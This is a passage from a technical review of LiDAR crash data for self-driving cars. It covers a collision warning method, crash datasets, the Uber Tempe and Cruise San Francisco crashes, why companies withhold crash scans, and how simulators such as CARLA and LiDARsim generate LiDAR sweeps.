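2. It groups the remaining points into objects, each of which needs at least five points close together.
3. It matches each object to the nearest one in the previous sweep, up to three metres away, and takes the difference in position as its velocity v.
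4. It smooths the velocity to reduce noise, with v̄(t) = 0.3 v(t) + 0.7 v̄(t − 1), where t − 1 is the previous sweep.
5. It assumes that each object keeps going at that velocity, so that after τ seconds its position is p + v̄τ.
6. It issues a warning if two predicted paths cross, if they come within two metres of each other, or if the objects' boxes will overlap.

No step uses a trained network, so a new junction requires only a scan of it while empty. However, when a driver brakes hard, the smoothed velocity takes about seven sweeps, or 0.7 seconds, to reflect 90% of the change. The five-point minimum can also exclude distant pedestrians because they return too few points.

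The path check can also warn about cars that would miss each other. It solves p₁ + s v̄₁ = p₂ + r v̄₂ for the times s and r at which the two cars reach the crossing point, and warns if both fall within the prediction horizon, even if they differ. For example, it still warns if one car reaches the point after half a second and the other after 1.8 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the first car would be 18 metres past the point when the second arrived.

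Al-Shimaysawee and colleagues tested it on 50 simulated accidents from DeepAccident, each about five seconds long:

| Prediction horizon | Collisions detected | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 37 | 9 | 13 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2 s | 40 | 5 | 17 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 3 s | 44 | 5 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

They recommend two seconds, because at three the assumption of constant velocity breaks down as drivers turn and brake. The scoring was somewhat loose. The team judged the outcomes by eye, and detected and missed collisions add up to 46, 45 and 49 for the same 50 recordings.

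The timing of the warnings and the rate of false alarms matter more than the precision and recall. The warnings generally came within about a second before or after the collision, and a warning after the impact can't help a driver. The 17 false alarms in 250 seconds of recording amount to one every 15 seconds, or nearly 6,000 a day at a junction with the same rate. Ordinary traffic would set off fewer than scenes built around an accident, but even one per cent of that rate would mean 59 a day, far more than the number of real crashes. The method needs no crash data for training, but only real recordings, mostly of uneventful traffic, can show whether its alarm rate would be tolerable.

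### Crashes recorded with cheaper sensors

Crash collections made without LiDAR are thousands of times larger than the Munich one. VZCrash, released by Bianconcini and colleagues at the fleet-tracking company Verizon Connect, has 31,090 verified crashes, recorded between 2020 and 2025 by 73,010 commercial vehicles in the United States. Each crash comes with 16 seconds of data from the accelerometer and gyroscope in the vehicle's dashcam, taken 100 times a second, and the GPS speed, taken once a second. The dataset also has 158,000 other events, including near-misses, potholes and trailers bumping into loading docks.

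The fleet's devices save a recording whenever a vehicle brakes, accelerates or jolts beyond a set limit. Machine-learning models then pick out the likely crashes, and trained reviewers watch the dashcam video and label them by three-way agreement. Crashes include any unintended contact, even with an animal, and accidentally leaving the road, so many of them are much milder than the airbag crashes in Waymo's record.

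Bianconcini and colleagues also measured how the amount of training data affects crash detection. They trained networks to tell crashes from other jolts, using between 1% and 100% of the training data. With 1%, or about 200 crashes, the networks beat a simple threshold on the dataset's own test set. The team then tried them on all 735,000 harsh driving events that a fleet of about 123,000 vehicles produced in 48 hours in February 2026, of which 143 were confirmed crashes. To find 108 of those crashes, the simple threshold raised 780 false alarms, while one of the networks raised 561 after training on 1% of the data, 70 after training on 5%, and 10 after training on all of it.

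A model trained on a few hundred crashes can therefore score well on a balanced test and still be nearly useless on the road. These results may not carry over to LiDAR, where the task is different, but they are a reason not to judge a detector by a handful of recorded accidents.

Video collections are also large. MM-AU (Jianwu Fang and colleagues, 2024) contains 11,727 dashcam videos of accidents, with 2.23 million bounding boxes. *SAVeD* (Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,119 videos of cars with driver-assistance systems, selected from more than 300,000 on social media. Of the 2,119, 1,040 show collisions and 602 show near-misses. People tend to upload dramatic footage, so these videos probably overrepresent spectacular crashes and are a poor guide to how often each kind of crash happens.

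None of this data can train a LiDAR detector, because accelerometers and dashcams don't record the shape of the wreck as a point cloud, which the detector takes as input. An accelerometer records how hard a truck was hit and from which direction, but not what hit it or where the other vehicle was two seconds earlier. A dashcam shows the other vehicle only when it is in front, and doesn't measure its distance. Zhai and colleagues therefore estimate depth with a neural network to calculate the time to collision, so errors in depth cause errors in timing. Videos and motion data can still help a simulation by supplying the sequence of events and the force of the impact.

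The most useful lesson of VZCrash is that an inexpensive sensor on 123,000 vehicles finds rare events far faster than an excellent one on a few thousand. At 143 crashes in two days, Verizon Connect's vehicles would reach a thousand in two weeks, and the true rate is probably higher because the reviewers checked only the 1,000 most suspicious events. Cars with LiDAR also have accelerometers, which trigger the airbags, and a carmaker could use the same signal to save the last few seconds of scans. Verizon Connect's reviewers similarly used jolts to find the relevant video, which the company has not released, citing privacy risks.

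## Why crash recordings are not kept or released

Cao and Ramezani (2022), in *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles*, gave three reasons why no public dataset contained sensor data from accidents. Crashes are rare, cars that collect training data tend to have unusually cautious drivers, and companies that record a crash are reluctant to release the complete data. They also wrote that only one fatal crash had involved a car with LiDAR, the 2018 collision in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

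That remark is out of date. Waymo alone now lists three crashes with a serious injury or death, and Chinese cars with LiDAR have probably had thousands of severe collisions, some of which must have been fatal. Driver caution does not explain much of the scarcity either. Waymo's cars have no driver, and Uber's test operator spent a third of her driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Tempe crash, also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents within 18 months in which Uber's cars were driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle ran into the Uber. Of the reasons given, the companies' reluctance to release data still holds up best.

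### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for automated driving. It had one Velodyne LiDAR on the roof with a range of over 100 metres, along with eight radars and ten cameras. On the evening of March 18, 2018, it was doing about 44 mph when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows how the software interpreted her:

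| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (first LiDAR detection) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
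| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The car was 74 metres from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before impact, so it must have been about 100 metres away when the LiDAR first detected the woman. The sensor did nearly as well as it could. The software failed because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification, and without them it could not determine that she was crossing. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

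When Uber's self-driving system finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second, as designed, in case of a false alarm. After that delay, it could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, so it only sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph.

Uber gave the investigators data from the whole 39-minute trip on public roads and played back the sensor recordings for them. The public got much less. It has a release of more than 400 pages, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which includes the table and a still image of the playback that KQED's *Safety Agency* reproduces. It also has video from a forward-facing camera, which Cao and Ramezani call the only crash footage released.

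The video is a poor substitute for the scans. The woman becomes visible in it about two seconds before impact, three seconds after the LiDAR detected her. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. Someone who had only the video would probably conclude that she came out of the dark too late for anyone to react.

At ten sweeps a second, the LiDAR would have scanned her about 50 times before the collision. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, the new version classified her as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Research groups with their own detectors would like to run the same test, but only Uber could, and the NTSB published the result as the company reported it.

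### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) published two outside reports on the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines. The table uses both sources and counts from the moment the Cruise car touched her:

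| Seconds | What happened | What the Cruise car registered |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | She is walking beside the road | LiDAR detects her, and the software classifies her correctly |
| −7.7 | She is crossing in front of the Cruise car | Predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could collide, but does not consider that they might |
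| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Is still tracking her, at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her | Loses track of her, then recognizes her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | She is lying in front of it | Detects occupied space, brakes and steers |
| 0 | Contact at 18.6 mph | Records a collision on its side |
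| 1.83 | The car sets off again after a brief stop | Tries to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | Has detected slipping wheels |

In the last instant before contact, the car's own body hid all of the victim except a raised leg from its LiDARs. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software used its last track of her, which was wrong, to locate the collision, and classified it as a side impact. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. Instead, the car tried to pull over, and a map error kept it from recognizing that it was already in the outermost lane. The LiDAR scans around the moment of contact are therefore more important than they would be for training an ordinary detector, but they contain very little of the victim.

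Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid her, which was when she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that the car had enough time, but that is true only if it had reacted instantly. Exponent suggests in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its own figure, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the self-driving car did. Outsiders can't check the calculation because Cruise blacked out most of the pages leading up to it.

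The recordings reached people outside the company in pieces. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that left out the dragging. Cruise showed journalists a slowed-down version over shared screens and stopped it just before its own car hit the woman. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready by 2:14 the next morning, but no employee was notified until 6:28. Cruise then tried to play it for regulators over poor internet connections without mentioning the dragging. The published reports include the LiDAR data only as pictures from Cruise's visualization software, although Exponent's engineers spent several days at the company going through the recordings frame by frame.

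### Two crashes from 2026

By April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed cases, the Tempe crash and a low-speed shuttle crash in Las Vegas in 2017. Two more were under way, both involving Waymo. In one, a robotaxi passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. In the other, a robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries.

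The NTSB's preliminary report on the Santa Monica crash, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), relies on video from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. It does not mention LiDAR, though the final report may. According to the NTSB, the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran between it and the SUV ahead, but according to the notice opening NHTSA's own investigation, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. A few LiDAR sweeps from the robotaxi would probably settle where the cars stood and when she became visible. They would also help check Waymo's claim that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, which The Robot Report calls difficult to verify because the company has released no video.

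Most crashes get no such investigation, and the public record is a few paragraphs from the company. In September 2026, an SUV in Los Angeles crossed three lanes at high speed and hit a Waymo head-on, pushing it backwards into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital with alleged serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the federal crash report, which contains a short account with the day and the street names blanked out.

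### Liability

A crash recording can show that a company was at fault. The Tempe recording showed that the software had tracked a person for five seconds without detecting that she was crossing. US law gives companies that cooperate with safety investigators some protection by barring the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This covers the report, but any scans a company put on a public server would be available to every lawyer, including those in later cases about the same software.

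The Quinn Emanuel report is marked "Privileged and Confidential" on every page and is public only because Cruise's board chose to release it. By then, the chief executive had resigned, nine other executives had lost their jobs, and Cruise had laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

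Much of this damage came from what Cruise had left out. California suspended Cruise's permit partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging. This is a strong argument for telling regulators everything, which is the lesson Koopman draws. But a company can do that without releasing data to researchers, and the case does not show that publishing the raw scans would have helped Cruise.

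### Trade secrets

Cruise blacked out parts of the Exponent report to protect confidential business information. The redactions include the software version, the number of exterior cameras, the titles of several tables, and nearly all of the analysis of how the software interpreted the second collision and what followed.

A competitor could learn a lot from another company's predictions and braking rules, but that is a poor reason to withhold the raw scans. The scans reveal where the sensors sit, how far they reach and how densely they sample, and Waymo already disclosed this by publishing its Open Dataset of ordinary drives. In the Tempe case, the software's classifications and predictions became public, although they are more sensitive than the scans, which did not. Liability seems to better explain why Waymo publishes ordinary drives but no crashes.

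### Privacy

A Cruise contractor who photographed the scene in San Francisco had instructions to bring his phone to the company instead of uploading the pictures. He believed this was to protect the injured woman's privacy. Several employees recalled that Cruise's chief executive wanted to release only four seconds of video so that viewers would not see her injuries. He was also eager to show that the Nissan had hit her first, so it is hard to know how much his choice had to do with privacy.

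LiDAR is less intrusive than video because a point cloud shows no recognizable faces at normal driving distances, but removing names and faces does not make a crash anonymous. Press coverage often gives the date, the place and the victim's age, and the shapes of the buildings in a scan can identify the junction even after its coordinates are deleted. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats information about an identifiable person as personal data and sets stricter rules for information about injuries. A publisher could remove the buildings, but the scan would then lack the background that a detector has to learn to ignore.

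### Storage and triggers

A LiDAR sweep of 110,000 points takes up 1.8 megabytes, at 16 bytes per point for three coordinates and an intensity. At 10 sweeps per second, an hour of driving produces 63 gigabytes. A car that covers 10,000 miles a year at an average of 30 mph would produce about 21 terabytes, and no carmaker will upload that much from millions of cars.

Storing only the crashes would take much less space, because 20 seconds of scans take up only 350 megabytes. At that size, scans of the 62,000 severe collisions a year estimated earlier for seven million cars would total 22 terabytes, about as much as a single car produces in a year of ordinary driving.

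Saving scans only after a crash is difficult because the car has to recognize that one has happened. Airbag deployment is an unreliable trigger. In Tempe, the Volvo killed a pedestrian at 39 mph and no airbag deployed. Its only reaction was to tighten the driver's seat belt 1.7 seconds after impact, when a second contact with the victim set off its road-departure detection. A system that saved scans only when an airbag deployed would lose many of the crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. A more sensitive trigger would also save scans when the car hits potholes or kerbs, and someone would have to sort through them.

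The recording then has to leave the car. According to Koopman, Cruise's car sent its remote operators a three-second video within seconds, but the company could not get the full logs until the car was back at its depot. Cruise gave the police a copy of the 14-second video so that they would not impound the car, and got it back to the depot that night. A private car goes to a repair shop or a scrapyard, along with any scans it has not uploaded.

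### Labelling

Cao and Ramezani describe labelling as extremely labour-intensive, since people do most of it by hand and check the rest. At the nuScenes rate of two labelled sweeps per second, a thousand 20-second crashes would need 40,000 labelled sweeps, the same number as in nuScenes. Sweeps showing deformed or overturned vehicles would take longer to label. However, the work of labelling cannot explain why companies do not release unlabelled scans, which other researchers could label themselves.

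### What the law makes cars record

Rules for event data recorders, the "black boxes" of cars, cover the vehicle's movement and the state of its safety equipment. The US rule, Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, doesn't require carmakers to install a recorder, but it specifies what any installed recorder must store, including speed, braking, seat-belt use and airbag deployment. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to extend the recording period before a crash from five seconds to 20, with ten samples a second, but it did not add LiDAR or camera data.

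The European Union has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. The technical requirements, set out in UN Regulation 160, cover the vehicle's motion and its restraints, and EU law requires the data to be anonymous. China's standard for event data recorders, GB 39732, has similar requirements. For cars that steer themselves in a motorway lane, UN Regulation 157 requires a separate log of when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it made an emergency manoeuvre. This log shows whether the driver or the system was driving, which is what courts and insurers most want to know, and it takes up almost no storage space. China has required a recorder for automated driving systems, under the standard GB 44497, since January 2026.

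In the Tempe crash, for example, the Volvo had Uber's equipment and the recording modules of an ordinary production car, which kept 8 to 15 seconds of data, depending on the module. The module for the driver-assistance systems recorded nothing about them because Uber's software had switched them off. From these modules alone, investigators would have known the car's speed and steering but not what its sensors had detected.

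Carmakers decide what data to keep beyond the legal minimum. Huawei publishes totals of severe collisions and avoidance manoeuvres, so its cars must report these events to the company in some form, but it is unclear from the totals whether the reports include LiDAR scans.

### Ways of sharing crash data

The best argument for secrecy is that it encourages companies to cooperate with investigators. The NTSB conducts its inquiries as fact-finding without adverse parties, and Uber gave it a comprehensive dataset. If the public could download everything a company handed over, its lawyers would probably advise it to hand over as little as the law allowed. Releasing the data could also be unfair, since the company that had the crash would face the legal consequences while its competitors trained on the data for free. A victim's family may also not want researchers replaying the death for years.

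Investigators could publish the scans after a case has closed and any lawsuits are over. The delay would remove much of the legal risk, and old scans are still useful for training because an overturned truck looks the same five years later. But only two investigations of automated driving had been completed by April 2026, so this would yield only a handful of recordings. NHTSA receives far more reports and could require companies to include the scans. It would then need to decide which parts to publish, and companies already redact most of the short texts they file.

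Another way is to give the data to an intermediary that all sides trust. US carmakers already do this in the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which the non-profit organization MITRE combines data on the equipment in their cars with police crash records and publishes the pooled results without showing any carmaker a competitor's figures. This works better for statistics than for point clouds, because developers need the scans themselves to train a detector. The intermediary could train or test models for others and return only the scores, but each company's LiDAR has its own resolution and mounting height, and somebody would have to pay to convert and label the scans.

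A company could also publish the movements of everyone involved and keep the scans private. Cao and Ramezani propose something close to this, rebuilding crashes in the CARLA simulator from the descriptions in NTSB reports. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path to find out when its own emergency braking would have reacted. Movements are much less sensitive than recordings. The published Cruise timeline gives some times to the hundredth of a second, but Exponent lists the speed at which the Nissan threw the woman as unknown. Anyone rebuilding the crash has to guess how she was thrown and the shape of her body as she tumbled, then calculate which laser pulses would have hit her.

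## How a simulator produces a LiDAR scan

Given the position and shape of everything in a scene, a computer can easily work out which surface each laser pulse hits. It is harder to predict which echoes a real sensor would detect, and harder still to give crashed vehicles the right shape.

### One laser pulse, step by step

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with its LiDAR 1.8 metres above the road. When a sweep begins, a van is lying on its side across the lane 40 metres ahead of the sensor, with its flat black roof facing the car. The sensor fires one pulse 0.05 seconds into the sweep, aimed straight ahead and one degree downwards.

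The simulator first computes where the pulse starts and which way it goes. Apart from the choice of letters, the formulas are those that Manivasagam and colleagues used in LiDARsim:

o = o₀ + vt

u = (cos θ cos φ, cos θ sin φ, sin θ)

Here o₀ is the sensor's position at the start of the sweep, v is the car's velocity and t is the time since the sweep began. The angle θ is the laser's vertical angle, and φ is the sensor's current horizontal angle. If the car is not pointing along the map's axes, the simulator also rotates u. In the example, o is 0.75 metres forward and 1.8 metres up, and u is (0.9998, 0, −0.0175).

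The next step is ray casting. The simulator extends a straight line from o in the direction u, checks which of the scene's surfaces it crosses, and keeps the nearest crossing. If a flat surface contains the point q and the vector m is perpendicular to it, the distance to the crossing is

d = (q − o)·m / (u·m)

For the van's roof, this gives a distance of (40 − 0.75) / 0.9998, or 39.26 metres, at a height of 1.1 metres. A real sensor would measure this distance by timing the echo, which would return after 262 billionths of a second.

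The strength of the echo depends on what the pulse hits. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, give the received power as

P = P₀D²ησ / (4πd⁴β²)

where P₀ is the transmitted power, D the diameter of the receiver, η the share of light that survives the air and the optics, and β the angular width of the beam. The cross-section σ measures how much light the target sends back. For a matt surface larger than the laser's spot, σ = πρβ²d² cos α, where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects and α is the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the surface. The power then simplifies to

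P = P₀D²ηρ cos α / (4d²)

and falls with the square of the distance. If a fragment is smaller than the spot, σ stays constant and the power falls with the fourth power of the distance, so small debris fades out much sooner than a car does.

The simulator must then decide whether the sensor detects the echo. A sensor rated for 200 metres on a surface that reflects 80% of the light can only just detect an echo from such a surface at that distance. The van's roof reflects 10% and is 39.26 metres away. Ignoring losses in the air, its echo is (0.1 / 0.8) × (200 / 39.26)² = 3.2 times as strong as the weakest the sensor can detect, so the pulse produces a point. But wrecks have plenty of folded metal, and if part of the roof is folded so that the beam strikes it at more than 72 degrees from the perpendicular, the echo is too weak and the scan has a hole there.

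Finally, the simulator adds a random error ε, typically a centimetre or two, to the distance d and places the point at o + (d + ε)u. It repeats the calculation for every pulse in the sweep, moving the other vehicles as it goes. LiDARsim updates their positions 360 times per sweep, once for each degree the sensor turns.

### What simple simulators leave out

CARLA does the ray casting but simplifies most of what follows. CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp* (2026), the current code for the sensor, computes the intensity of an echo as

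I = e^(−ad)

where a is the loss per metre in the air, 0.004 by default according to CARLA's *LidarDescription.h*. The formula has no term for the material or the angle. The van's black roof, its number plate and its windscreen would all have an intensity of 0.85 at 39 metres, although a real number plate reflects strongly and glass often returns nothing.

CARLA also drops echoes in the wrong places. By default it discards 45% of the pulses at random before casting them, which thins out points on the road surface as much as on the windscreen. It then discards some of the weaker echoes, with a probability that rises as the intensity falls below 0.8. At the default settings, this second step starts at 56 metres and removes only 6.5% of the remaining points at 100 metres. Real scans lose fewer pulses, about 10% in the LiDARsim recordings, but those losses cluster on windows, dark paint and slanted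 panels.

CARLA's other LiDAR defaults, listed in its *Sensors reference*, also need changing. The range is 10 metres, and 32 lasers send out a total of 56,000 pulses a second. At ten turns a second, each laser fires every two degrees, which would leave gaps of 1.4 metres between points at 40 metres. The measured distances have no random error unless the user adds it.

The most damaging simplification is that nothing moves while CARLA computes a measurement. If the simulation runs at ten steps a second, a full sweep shows a single instant. *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022) notes that most other simulators also capture each sweep in one simulation frame, to save computing time. In a real sweep, the beams take 25 milliseconds to cross a truck that fills a quarter of the view. A truck doing 30 metres per second moves 75 centimetres in that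 time, so it appears longer or shorter than it is. Running CARLA at 100 steps a second reduces the problem because each step covers only a tenth of a turn, but it requires ten times as many steps.

Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues measured how such omissions affect driving software. They recorded twenty 20-second drives on a Californian motorway, rebuilt each one in simulation, and ran the same software on the real and simulated scans. Detection agreement is the average precision of the detections on simulated scans, treating the detections on real scans as correct. The last column shows the distance between the car's two planned positions five seconds ahead.

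| Simulated scans | Detection agreement | Difference in planned position |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves during a sweep | 0.49 | 4.57 m |
| Everything moves, but beams are evenly spaced | 0.73 | 3.35 m |
| Everything moves, and beams are spaced as on the real sensor | 0.77 | 3.22 m |
| The same, without the points that the real sensor missed | 0.75 | 3.30 m |
| The same as the third row, with multiple echoes added | 0.79 | 2.71 m |
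| The same as the third row, with distances corrected | 0.88 | 1.80 m |
| Distances corrected and missed points removed | 0.93 | 0.92 m |

Nearly all of the gain between the first and third rows comes from the movement of other vehicles. The car's own movement made little difference, probably because the driving software already corrects for it.

A pulse can return more than one echo when it partly passes through or bounces off something, such as glass, leaves or a wet surface. These multiple echoes made up about 5% of the points, but adding them moved the planned position half a metre closer to the real one. They may matter more after a crash, which can leave broken glass, smoke and steam in front of the sensor, but these recordings contain only ordinary traffic.

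No simulator could match the last two rows by itself, because the team copied the corrections from the real scans. With distances corrected and missed points removed, the simulated scan is close to the real scan minus its extra echoes and stray points, but the car's planned position was still off by almost a metre. Some of the errors would not have shown up in detection scores alone, since a detector can have the same average precision on two sets of scans while missing different cars.

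Neural networks can learn to predict lost echoes where simple rules get them wrong. *PCGen* (2022) uses a small network to estimate the chance of an echo, given the distance, the angle and the surface's intensity. *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022) trains a network on camera images paired with real scans, and the network reproduces both the missing points on glass and the bright returns from number plates. Both approaches depend on their training examples, so a network trained only on intact cars has little basis for predicting the echoes from a torn door.

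### Rigid and deformable vehicles

Engine-based simulators can stage any collision, but most treat vehicles as rigid bodies, meaning that they can move and spin but never change shape. When two such vehicles touch, the engine calculates an impulse J that pushes them apart. For a straight collision between masses m₁ and m₂ with speeds v₁ and v₂,

J = (1 + e)(v₁ − v₂) m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

and the striking vehicle loses J/m₁ of speed while the struck one gains J/m₂. The number e is 0 if they stay together and 1 if they bounce apart without losing energy.

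If a 1,500-kilogram car moving at 15 metres per second hits a stationary car of the same mass, with a coefficient of restitution (e) of 0.1, the impulse is 12,375 kilogram metres per second. After the collision, the first car moves at 6.75 metres per second and the second at 8.25. Their combined kinetic energy falls by about half, from 169 to 85 kilojoules. In a real crash, most of the missing energy goes into crushing the bodywork. A rigid-body engine subtracts it without changing either car's shape.

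CARLA works this way, according to *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used it to generate collisions. Its scans can therefore show vehicles about to collide, spinning, or stopped at odd angles across the road. They can also show the underbody of a rolled car, if the artist modelled one. But they contain no crumpled fronts, detached bumpers or broken windows. A detector that has to recognize wrecks needs examples of such damage, though its absence hardly matters for training a model to predict collisions.

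Deformable bodies supply it. In the driving game BeamNG, for example, a vehicle is a mesh of small masses connected by springs and dampers. Each link pulls on its ends with a force

F = k(L − L₀) + b · dL/dt

where L is its current length, L₀ its natural length, k its stiffness and b its damping. If the force exceeds a set limit, L₀ changes for good, which is a dent. Beyond a higher limit the link breaks, and a part can come off. The outer surface follows the masses, so the ray casting works exactly as before on the new shape.

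Simulating vehicles as masses connected by springs takes a lot of computing time. A one-kilogram mass on a spring with a stiffness of a million newtons per metre vibrates about 160 times a second, and a simple simulation of it becomes unstable if a step lasts longer than two milliseconds. Each 0.1-second sweep therefore needs at least 50 steps for every mass in both vehicles. The realism of the damage also depends on the stiffness and breaking limits chosen for each part, so a simulated car can crumple convincingly but differently from the same model in a crash test.

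Simulating how cars deform doesn't improve the laser model. *NIDAR* (2026) finds that engine-based simulators in general either leave out intensity or estimate it by rule of thumb. *A Unified Generative Framework for Realistic Lidar Simulation in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Haghighi, Dianati and colleagues, 2023) proposes correcting the scans after the simulator produces them. Its method converts a CARLA sweep into an image with one row per laser, where each pixel holds a distance and an intensity. A network then alters the image to resemble real scans and separately predicts which pulses would not return. The network doesn't need a matching real scan for each simulated one, which is useful for crashes because no matching scans exist. However, it learned what real scans look like from ordinary traffic, so it might make a wrecked car look more intact.

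### LiDARsim

Manivasagam and colleagues built LiDARsim at Uber's self-driving division because hand-built scenes were too uniform and cost thousands of dollars per city block. Their fleet drove along each street three times on average. Software aligned the scans, deleted everything that moved, and kept one point per four-centimetre cube. It then replaced each remaining point with a small disc that faces the same way as the surface around it and stores the intensity, distance and angle that the real LiDAR recorded.

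For vehicles, the software collected the points that fell inside a labelled bounding box over 25 seconds. A passing LiDAR rarely sees every side of a car, so the software added a mirror image of the points, assuming cars are symmetrical, and turned the result into discs as well. To create a new scene, a user places vehicles from this library on a scanned street and casts rays at the discs.

A neural network then estimates the probability that each pulse produces a point. Its input is the simulated sweep, formatted as an image 64 lasers high and 2,048 pulses wide, together with the stored intensities and angles. The simulator randomly keeps or drops each point according to its probability.

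To test the scans, the team trained vehicle detectors on 100,000 sweeps of different kinds and scored all of them on real sweeps of ordinary city traffic, with an IoU threshold of 0.7:

| Training sweeps | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Real | 75.2 |
| Simulated, losing the same echoes as the real sweep | 72.3 |
| Simulated, with losses from the network | 71.6 |
| Simulated, losing 10% of echoes at random | 69.4 |
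| Simulated, losing no echoes | 69.2 |
| Simulated with the network, but with 140 artist-made vehicle models | 65.9 |

Dropping echoes at random works barely better than dropping none. Replacing the scanned vehicles with artist-made ones lowers the score by 5.7 points, more than twice the drop from leaving out the network. The shapes of the vehicles mattered more than the lost echoes. This is discouraging for simulating crashes, because shape is the part of a crash that simulators have the least data on.

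Adding the 100,000 simulated sweeps to 100,000 real ones raised the score from 75.2 to 77.6. With only 10,000 real sweeps, the simulated ones raised it from 60.0 to 73.5. On KITTI, a detector trained on LiDARsim scored 73.7, compared with 80.0 for one trained on KITTI's own scans. A detector trained on CARLA's LiDAR scored only 11.5, because CARLA cast rays at simplified outlines of the vehicles. The score rose to 42.2 when the team used the full 3D models instead. These figures are from 2020, and CARLA has changed since.

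The team also ran a detector trained on real scans in simulated versions of the real test scenes. Its average precision was 77.9 on the simulated scans and 75.2 on the real ones, and it found or missed the same vehicles in 86.5% of cases. In the other 13.5%, the simulation mispredicted whether the detector would find the vehicle.

LiDARsim could show a wreck only if the fleet had scanned one. Its library includes cars with an open bonnet or boot, so it can represent unusual shapes. But mirroring would misrepresent a car with a crushed left wing. If the LiDAR had scanned both sides, the mirror image of the intact right wing would cover the damage, and if it had scanned only the left, both wings would appear crushed. The vehicles are also rigid, so a simulated collision does not damage them.

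### Neural fields and Gaussian splats

Newer reconstruction methods replace the discs with a scene model that an optimizer can adjust until the simulated scans match the recorded ones. A neural radiance field is a neural network that takes a position and a viewing direction and outputs how solid the scene is at that position and how it reflects light. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as millions of small translucent blobs, each with a position, size, orientation and opacity. For LiDAR, each blob also has an intensity and a probability that the pulse does not return.

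In both cases a pulse passes through several semi-transparent samples, and the simulator has to combine them into one distance. If the samples have opacities a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, in order of distance, the weight of sample i is

wᵢ = aᵢ(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aᵢ₋₁)

and the simulated distance is the weighted average. Say that a pulse aimed at the van's roof meets a blob of opacity 0.2 at 39.0 metres, one of 0.9 at 39.3 metres, and a solid wall at 45 metres. The weights are 0.2, 0.72 and 0.08, and the average distance is 39.7 metres. Nothing is there, so the scan has a point floating behind the roof. Taking the distance at which the weights add up to more than half gives 39.3 metres, which is right. Qian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *URL-Sim*, include both kinds of distance in their training objective, which pushes the blobs towards real surfaces.

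The URL-Sim paper compares its method with six others on four Waymo scenes with moving road users. It reports an F-score, which combines the share of simulated points within five centimetres of a real point with the share of real points within five centimetres of a simulated one. URL-Sim scored 0.968, the best earlier splatting method 0.946 and the best neural field 0.920. The difference in speed was much larger. On one graphics card, URL-Sim produced 17.6 sweeps a second, more than a real LiDAR does, while that neural field needed five seconds for each sweep.

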